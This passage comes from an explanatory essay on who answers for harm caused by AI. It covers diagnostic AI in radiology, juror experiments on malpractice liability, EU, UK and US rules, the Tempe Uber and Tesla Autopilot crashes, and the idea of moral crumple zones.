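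In the tumour case, the doctor should tell the patient what she looked for, that the AI had flagged nothing, and how much weight she gave that. If Kiener is right about strict answerability, she owes the patient this explanation even if she took every care. She can't explain why the AI missed the tumour, but the hospital can ask the manufacturer and pass on the answer.

### Overruling an AI that is right

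A doctor who dismissed an AI's warning about a tumour can't claim that nobody could have known about it. But many such warnings are false.

Suppose the AI processes 1,000 scans, of which ten show a tumour. It flags nine of the ten, and also 90 scans of healthy people. Only nine of its 99 flags, or one in eleven, are correct. If the doctor followed every flag, she would send 90 healthy people for further tests, so the hospital needs her to dismiss most of them. If she correctly dismisses all 90 false alarms but wrongly dismisses one real tumour, she has judged 98 of the 99 flags correctly, but the patient's lawyer will show the court only the one she got wrong.

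The court would consider whether a responsible radiologist could have dismissed this particular flag, so her reason matters. She may have compared the scan with one from two years before and seen what looked like the same scar, which is a sensible reason even though it led her to the wrong conclusion. If she dismissed the flag without looking because the AI had raised so many false alarms that week, she was at fault.

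She also has more to explain than in the previous case, because the patient will want to know why she trusted her own judgement over a warning that turned out to be correct. She can answer much more convincingly if she wrote down her reason at the time than if she has to reconstruct it a year later.

### When nothing goes wrong

In the other two cases treatment starts in time, so the patient has no claim for negligence, because negligence requires harm. The doctor may still have been careless. If she approved the AI's correct finding without opening the scan, she behaved no better than a doctor who did the same when the AI had missed a tumour.

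Medical boards can discipline a doctor for how she uses a diagnostic AI even when civil courts can't hold her liable. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, advised that a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation without a rationale of her own may fall below the standard of care, even if the outcome is good. It also advised doctors who depart from a recommendation to document why.

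If a doctor finds a tumour that the AI missed, the patient mainly needs to hear about the tumour. But the doctor should also report the miss to the hospital and the manufacturer, because the same AI will process the next patient's scan.

### How jurors judge doctors who used AI

Courts have decided too few cases about medical AI to show how they will treat doctors who use it, so researchers have asked ordinary people to act as jurors in hypothetical cases. In these experiments, a doctor harms a patient either by following a wrong AI diagnosis or by overruling a correct one.

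Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment on radiologists' legal liability in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version left out AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not given its error rates.

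In the brain bleed case, over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it but the radiologist hadn't. Each group had at most a few hundred people, so the drop from 56% to 50% could easily be chance, but the rise to nearly three-quarters is much larger.

Some of this rise is reasonable, because a doctor who dismissed a warning may well be more at fault than one who had none. But participants seem to have overestimated how much an AI's result proves. Among those who read that both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half sided with the patient when they weren't told the AI's false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong), compared with a third of those who were told. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as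 magic and forget that it makes mistakes.

These percentages would give a doctor a strong reason to follow the AI. Suppose they applied to every harmful mistake, and that wrongly following the AI would harm a patient as much as wrongly overruling it. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong. If the doctor follows it, she makes a harmful mistake and loses the lawsuit with probability 0.50 × *p*. If she overrules it, the probability is 0.75 × (1 − *p*). Overruling is safer for her only when *p* is above 0.6, so a doctor who thought only about lawsuits would sometimes follow an AI she believed was probably wrong. This calculation is only an illustration, because both of Bernstein's cases involved a missed abnormality and neither involved unnecessary treatment.

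In a second experiment, published in 2026 as *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group varied when the radiologist used the AI. The 282 participants read about a patient who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

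Of the 142 people told about a single reading, 106 (74.7%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) told about two readings. A second look is some evidence of care, so the difference isn't irrational. But the experiment can't show whether people were influenced by the extra reading or by the radiologist having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

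### Treatment decisions

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested how people judge a doctor's treatment decision. They recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356, excluding the others mostly for failing comprehension checks. In the study's scenario, an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient. The AI was therefore wrong whenever the doctor accepted its advice and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

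Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added 248 German doctors because German courts usually appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often settles whether the doctor was negligent. The table gives the average ratings; higher numbers mean the decision seemed more reasonable.

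| The doctor's decision | US laypeople, 2020 | US laypeople, 2023 | German laypeople | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts advice to give the higher dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects advice to give the higher dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

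Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, departing from both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended the higher dose, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose didn't seem more reasonable than one who accepted it. These results suggest that malpractice law may not discourage doctors from following unorthodox advice from an AI, although some legal scholars had expected it to.

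Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the earlier findings. The overall pattern is the same, but among Americans the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. They also describe the ratings for accepting and rejecting the higher dose as equivalent. The American data are still compatible with a difference of about 0.4 points in favour of accepting, so Americans may still slightly favour following the AI.

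The German doctors were more lenient than both groups of laypeople. They may better understand how difficult these decisions are, or they may be protecting their own profession. The doctors came from four academic hospitals and may differ from the experts whom German courts appoint.

Real jurors would hear expert witnesses and deliberate with one another, which could change their judgement considerably. The participants also knew that the patient had come to harm, and people tend to find a decision less reasonable once they know that harm followed. The majority's opinion does not establish whether the doctor was at fault.

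### What the rules require of the doctor

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

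Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the hospital must choose particular people to oversee the AI, but the duty to choose them remains the hospital's. The article doesn't make those people liable for what the AI misses. It also doesn't require the hospital to name them to patients or to choose the doctor who signs the report. A doctor who runs her own practice can have the same duties as a hospital, because the Act's definition of a deployer includes individuals.

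These duties don't apply to diagnostic AI yet. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the high-risk rules still cover such devices after the 2026 amendments. But according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* adds that the Commission may limit the requirements where medical device law already imposes similar ones.

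Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the Act doesn't apply to systems already on the market by the deadline unless the maker significantly changes them, though a separate deadline covers those meant for public authorities. A private clinic that buys an AI in 2027 and keeps it unchanged might therefore never have to assign anyone to oversee it.

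The Act also does little to help the patient get an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, but only for systems in a separate list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A rejected job applicant may therefore have a right under this article that a patient with a missed tumour lacks.

American rules more often address the doctor directly. A Texas law in force since September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients that they used it. In California, a licensed professional, not an AI, must decide whether an insurer may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The Federation of State Medical Boards considers the doctor responsible for how she responds to an AI's recommendations, but its guidance isn't binding until a state board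 adopts it.

In the UK, NHS England's guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision. It also warns, as Lawton and colleagues report, that professionals may be legally accountable for decisions they make with an AI's support. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, holds them responsible for decisions they make using AI.

British doctors have a professional duty of candour, which requires them to tell a patient when something has gone wrong, apologise and explain the likely effects. English healthcare providers, including hospitals, have a similar legal duty after serious incidents. Neither duty depends on fault, so British practice already includes something close to strict answerability. The Compensation Act 2006 also makes it easier to apologise by providing that an apology isn't by itself an admission of negligence.

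### Is the doctor the right person to name?

There is a good case for naming the doctor. She accepted a duty of care when she took on the patient, before anyone knew what the AI would miss. Unlike an engineer, she can also explain the result in light of the patient's symptoms. And patients who trusted her would probably find it strange to hear from the manufacturer but not from her.

This describes a family doctor or an oncologist better than a radiologist, who may read sixty scans in a day and never meet any of the patients. She still has a duty of care to them, but no relationship that would make her the natural person to break the news. The hospital might therefore ask the oncologist to talk to the patient, with the radiologist there to explain how she read the scan.

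Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks". The clinician would absorb liability for an AI that she doesn't fully understand and had little say in choosing, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford Teaching Hospitals, declared in the paper that he was "a potential liability sink".

The argument rests mainly on English law making doctors easier to sue than manufacturers. A patient who sues the manufacturer under product liability has to identify a defect in an opaque system, which requires expensive experts. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates modern software, and software supplied without hardware may not even count as a product. Courts also judge whether a product was defective at the time of supply, which makes it hard to take later updates into account. If the patient sues over the doctor's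 negligence instead, the hospital has to pay any damages as her employer, so there is money to collect. Fotheringham and Smith reach a similar conclusion in *Accidental injustice*. They expect courts in England and Wales to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm that software defects cause.

Courts won't necessarily find careful doctors negligent. The patient still has to show that no responsible body of doctors would have acted as his doctor did. If she read the scan properly and the tumour was barely visible, the claim should fail. The patient can't easily sue the manufacturer either, so he bears the loss himself.

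The worry about liability sinks is better founded when courts expect more of doctors than they can do. A judge might reason that the doctor should have caught the error because the guidance gave her the final decision, without considering whether anyone could have caught it in the four minutes she had. Lawton and colleagues present this as a risk and don't cite a case in which it happened. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, gave a similar warning about the NHS in 2026, according to Developments Today's *AI in Healthcare Raises Liability Concerns*.

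Even when the hospital pays, the finding of negligence is against the doctor. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in serious errors may develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and that some have killed themselves. Many clinicians cope partly by learning from what happened, which is harder if nobody can explain why the AI erred. The easiest lesson to draw may be to stop using it.

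### Sharing the cost and the explanation

One remedy is to make manufacturers easier to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases that are too complex for the victim to prove. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawton and colleagues call for similar reforms in the UK. Such reforms would help a patient whose scan went through a defective AI, but an AI that misses one tumour in ten may not be defective if its maker disclosed that error rate.

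Another possibility is to let the doctor or the hospital recover some of the money from the manufacturer. English law already allows a person who is liable for damage to claim a contribution from others who are liable for the same damage. But the doctor would have to prove that the manufacturer was liable, which is as difficult for her as for the patient, and the manufacturer may have excluded such claims in its contract. A hospital with enough bargaining power could instead insist on a contract that requires the manufacturer to indemnify it for the AI's errors.

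Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham propose that clinicians and software companies pay into a shared insurance scheme for harm involving AI. If the scheme paid without requiring proof of negligence, it would cover patients who were harmed even though their doctor did everything right, which neither of the other remedies does reliably. But if a software company's premiums stayed the same however many tumours its AI missed, the company would have less reason to improve it. The scheme should therefore charge more for systems with a worse record.

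Lawton and colleagues also suggest that the AI predict what would happen under each treatment and leave the recommendation to the doctor and patient. They think doctors would more readily accept liability for decisions they understood and had made themselves. This suits the choice between insulin and tablets better than the search for a tumour. Even if an AI only highlights part of a scan, the highlight is still a warning, and Bernstein's participants might judge a doctor just as harshly for dismissing it.

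None of these schemes gives the patient an explanation, so the doctor would still have to give him one. But she could speak more openly if he didn't need to prove her negligent to get his treatment paid for. She could tell him that she had hesitated over the shadow and that the AI's result had reassured her, without worrying that whether he received any money depended on what she said.

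## Who answers for a self-driving car when nobody is driving it?

A doctor who relies on a diagnostic AI still signs the report, but a passenger asleep in a driverless taxi makes no decision about how it drives. If the taxi kills someone, police can't start by questioning the driver, as they normally would, because there isn't one.

Most cars that steer themselves still have a driver to answer for them. With what engineers call a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the driver must watch the road and take over whenever necessary. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. At Level 4, the car doesn't need a driver within the area and conditions it was built for. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car isn't travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

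A driver who has to monitor the car is at fault if she doesn't, but a passenger without that duty can't be at fault for neglecting it. Other people may be at fault for a crash, but they made their decisions months earlier in an office, and each decided only part of what the car does.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

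| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that wasn't moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, which it soon expected to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
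| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

The system failed partly because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it couldn't determine that Herzberg was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

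Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off during tests. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. But her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her failure to monitor the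 road as the probable cause.

But the NTSB also found serious failings at Uber's self-driving division, which had no safety department and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 the division removed the second employee from each car, partly to run more cars. That left one person to watch the road and record unusual events. Managers could review video of the operators but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the video of Vasquez. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and they described her distraction as a typical effect of supervising a machine that usually works. They also criticised Arizona for weak oversight of such tests.

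### Who went to court over Tempe

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, to review the case. In a March 2019 letter, Polk concluded, without explaining why, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The case then went back to the local office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, recounts that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

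In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road, NHPR reported.

There was no responsibility gap in Tempe. Vasquez neglected a duty she had accepted and been trained for, and Uber's managers had good reason to expect that some operators would do the same. But her failure was much easier to prosecute than the company's. It lasted a few seconds, a camera recorded it, and it resembled the familiar offence of a driver looking at her phone. The company's failure consisted of several decisions that each removed a safeguard, and probably no single manager made all of them.

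If the same software had been driving with nobody in the car, prosecutors would have had no safety driver like Vasquez to charge. They might have investigated the managers more closely, or charged nobody.

### Dividing the fault between driver and maker

A civil jury can divide the fault, while a criminal court must convict or acquit each defendant. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

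In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible in August 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which argued for reversal. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That limit would be about $128 million. The appeal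 was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026), so the verdict may not stand. In 2023, a California jury cleared Tesla over another fatal crash in which the family blamed Autopilot.

The jury's percentages divide the compensation but not the duty to explain. Only McGee can tell the family why he reached for his phone at that speed, and only Tesla can tell them why it let drivers use Autopilot on that road. If Kiener is right that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are responsible too, McGee and Tesla each owe the family a full explanation of their own part.

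The punitive damages are closer to blame, because they are meant to punish as well as deter. But they punish the company, and the jury didn't have to decide which of its employees had done wrong.

### Immunity for the person in the driver's seat

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would move most of the criminal risk away from the person in the car. The Act calls her the "user-in-charge" if she is in a position to control an authorised car while it drives itself. In that role, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light or hits a cyclist, the police can't charge her with careless driving.

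She loses her immunity if the car issues a "transition demand", telling her to take control within a certain time, and she hasn't done so when the time runs out. She can then be guilty of a driving offence like anyone else. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it isn't authorised to. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, and she commits a separate offence if she sets off in a car that is obviously in a dangerous state.

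This seems fair to her as long as the demand gives her enough time. The Act requires the government to set rules ensuring, as far as reasonably practicable, that any lawful user, including people with disabilities, can notice the warning and has time to prepare. The car must also cope safely if she doesn't respond. Uber's system, by contrast, sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Every authorised car will have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or software developer, which must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. A public register will name this company, so a victim can at least identify it. A taxi with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government can fine the company responsible, order it to stop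 the same thing happening again or make it compensate people. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless.

When an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer will normally compensate anyone injured. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires this and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever is liable. The victim therefore avoids the expensive argument about defective software that patients face when they sue the maker of a diagnostic AI.

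Little of this protects anyone yet, because none of these parts of the 2024 Act took effect when Parliament passed it. The law firm Shoosmiths points out in *Automated Vehicles Act* that the government must first write many detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so at the end of 2026 a British driver can't yet assume she may stop watching the road.

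### The individual whom the company nominates

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also lets the government require each company to nominate a person to be responsible for the information the company gives the regulator. The company must have that person's consent to the nomination.

This looks rather like a blank check, since someone agrees in advance to be liable for what others do. If the company gives the regulator false safety information, or withholds information it had to provide, the nominated individual commits the same offence and could go to prison for up to five years. The maximum is 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and someone then dies in one. That more serious offence seems to be worded broadly enough to include the nominated individual.

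But unlike the general who signs a blank check, the nominated individual isn't guilty if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The Act therefore still requires fault, in a sense, but makes her prove that she had none. By consenting, she takes on a duty to see that the information is accurate, and she can be at fault for neglecting it, so Kiener's objection that a declaration can't put a blameless person at fault doesn't apply. She can realistically fulfil this duty, because she can question the engineers, compare the company's safety report with the test results and refuse to send the report.

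Suppose the taxi company's tests had shown that its network often missed people carrying bulky loads, and the company left this out of its report to the regulator. After the taxi kills the man with the carpet, a court could convict the nominated individual unless she proves she took proper care. If nobody had tested for bulky loads and no rule required it, the company had nothing to disclose, and the man's widow couldn't blame the nominated individual for what the company didn't know.

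In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco, and the taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise, which ran the taxi, later admitted to filing a federal report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A person in the position the British Act creates would have had strong personal reasons to correct the report before Cruise filed it.

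The Act also lets the government question other employees. It may require a company to produce a particular employee for an interview, and she commits an offence if she refuses to answer without a reasonable excuse. Prosecutors generally can't use her answers against her, which removes one of the main reasons to say little. But officials can't pass on what they learn unless the law authorises it, so the victim's family might never hear what she said.

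### A supervisor in Germany, a company in California

Since July 2021, German law has required every driverless vehicle to have a human "technical supervisor". The supervisor doesn't drive or watch the road continuously. If the vehicle meets a situation it can't handle, such as a lorry blocking its lane, it stops safely and may suggest a manoeuvre for her to approve. She must switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if it has stopped.

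The vehicle's owner has to make sure someone carries out these tasks and is liable, without proof of fault, for most injuries the vehicle causes. The owner's insurance pays, up to a legal maximum. The supervisor is liable for her own mistakes. If she approved a manoeuvre without looking at the camera image and the vehicle hit a cyclist, she could face a charge of causing injury or death by negligence. If the taxi never signalled a problem before hitting the man with the carpet, she did nothing wrong. Germany therefore names an individual to deal with problems the vehicle reports, and the owner's insurer pays for harm from problems the vehicle doesn't detect.

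California focuses more on companies. A manufacturer needs a state permit to run driverless cars on public roads and must show that it can pay up to $5 million in damages. For years the police had no good way to deal with traffic offences by these cars. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, state law has allowed police to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit, though the notice doesn't work like an ordinary fine.

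| Where the car drives itself | Who mainly answers for its driving | Individual with duties of her own | In force at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars with driver assistance | The driver, sometimes with the maker | The driver | Yes |
| Britain, under the 2024 Act | The authorised company | The user-in-charge after a transition demand; the nominated individual for safety information | Not these parts, on the government's timetable |
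| Germany, driverless vehicles | The owner, with an insurer | The technical supervisor | Yes, since 2021 |
| California, driverless cars | The manufacturer with the permit | Nobody specified for the car's driving | Yes; police notices since July 2026 |

None of these laws requires an individual to accept blame for whatever the car does. Where they single someone out, they assign her particular tasks and hold her liable for doing them badly. Legislators may simply have been cautious, but this approach also fits the philosophical objections to accepting open-ended blame in advance.

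### When a maker promises to pay

Some carmakers have offered to take responsibility before any law required it. In 2015 Håkan Samuelsson, then head of Volvo Cars, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes has made a narrower commitment for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system it began selling in Germany in 2022. The company accepts responsibility for crashes the system causes while driving, provided the driver has used it properly and takes over when asked. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for damage its automated parking function causes in China, so that owners needn't claim on their own insurance.

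Each promise is limited. Mercedes hasn't promised to pay if a driver crashes while changing lanes 20 seconds after Drive Pilot prompts her to take over. BYD's promise applies in the car park but not on the motorway. Volvo's was about cars it hadn't begun to sell, so it was more a statement of policy than an offer a victim could use.

The promises also mean less than they may seem to. Makers are already liable for defective products, and a company can't release a driver from criminal liability. The police could still charge a driver who ignored the car's warning, whatever Mercedes had told her. It may also be unclear who can enforce the promises. A buyer may have a claim under her contract, but a pedestrian whom the car hits has no contract with the maker, and a chief executive's remark at a press event may not give him a claim.

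The maker can take on a debt by promising to pay it, as a parent does when she guarantees her son's mortgage. If the maker keeps its promise, the victim gets money sooner. Benavides's family waited more than six years for a verdict against Tesla, and an appeal followed.

A maker's promise to pay doesn't guarantee victims an explanation. If the maker pays at once, there is no trial, so its engineers don't have to testify and its documents may stay private. It might also ask the family to sign a confidentiality agreement. Because Tesla fought the case, the evidence about Autopilot came out in public. A maker that wants to give victims an explanation as well as money should promise to publish the car's data and let the family question someone who helped design it.

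The promise doesn't give the victim someone to blame, either, because paying for a crash doesn't show that the maker's engineers did anything wrong.

### What a named engineer or executive adds

A company and its insurer can do several things better than an individual could. The insurer can pay the widow of the man with the carpet without proof that anyone was careless, and the company can correct every taxi in the fleet at once. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, monitored operators in real time and stopped its software from discarding an object's earlier positions. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. These changes did not require any engineer to accept blame, but Uber made them only after Herzberg had died.

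An independent investigation may also explain the crash better than anyone at the company could. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and American courts can't use its reports as evidence in a claim for damages, but it could still establish what the car did in each of the last six seconds before the crash. However, it attributes the decision to remove the second operator to Uber without naming the managers who made it. Herzberg's family could read that Uber wanted to run more cars, but they couldn't ask those managers whether anyone had warned that an operator working alone would stop paying attention.

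A named person could answer that sort of question. The engineer who judged the taxi's network ready, or the executive who chose the opening date, could tell the widow whether anyone had objected at the time. Someone who wasn't involved in those decisions could tell her little beyond what is in the report.

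## Can the named person prevent the harm, or only take the blame for it?

A named engineer may be able to tell the widow how the taxi killed her husband, but that doesn't mean the engineer could have prevented his death. The remote operator couldn't have prevented it, because she had a dozen taxis on her screen and no time to intervene. If companies and armies mostly name people like the operator, families will have someone to blame without pedestrians being any safer.

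Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave this problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

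Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from accidents that long predate today's AI. On 28 March 1979, two workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off water to the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators switched off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water, and part of the core melted.

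No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed human error. A presidential commission described wider failings at the plant, but concluded that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. The controls gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and the stall warning stopped although the plane was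 still stalled. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again. Airbus had begun to replace these sensors but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

Elish argues that the rules make this outcome likely. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the handover still goes wrong, the autopilot hasn't malfunctioned, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

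Operators are not always blamed for accidents with automated machines. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, while its display showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public learned of these accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technician also had no way to know that anything was wrong. So a moral crumple zone seems most likely to form soon after a well-publicised accident in which an operator visibly did something wrong, as Rafaela Vasquez did in Tempe.

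This leads to the objection that naming a person tends to put responsibility on whoever has the least control. An operator is easy to identify and is usually the last person able to act, but by then she can do the least about the danger.

Elish chose her accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. She also doesn't claim the operators did nothing wrong. The Air France pilots had enough information and, for a while, enough time to recover. An operator who becomes a moral crumple zone may therefore be partly at fault and still take far more than their share of the blame.

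The objection doesn't apply equally to every proposal. The general who signs a blank check is far removed from the nearest operator, and naming her might even protect the captain who launched the aircraft. The captain acts too late to change much, but the general may have even less control over the attack because she is too remote from the launch to know what needs changing.

### What would count as enough control?

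Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", but for years few of them defined it in any detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human in the loop isn't enough, because that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on.

They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is her own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go into the street and help someone but be unable to, because his way of deciding doesn't respond well enough to that reason. A woman who settles an important question by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she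 can't blame it for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of how people decide and act. They set two conditions for meaningful control over it:

1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for it.

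A well-known image classifier shows how tracking can fail. It learned to tell wolves from huskies and did well on new photographs, but it was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The drone that hit the ambulance failed in a similar way. The major wanted to destroy lorries because they supplied the enemy, but the drone followed warm engines in any vehicle.

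A system doesn't have to respond to every relevant reason to satisfy the tracking condition. How responsive it must be depends on what people use it for, and someone has to decide what is good enough. Changing the system's surroundings can also help. A car that can't deal safely with pedestrians may still satisfy the condition if it drives only in lanes that pedestrians can't enter.

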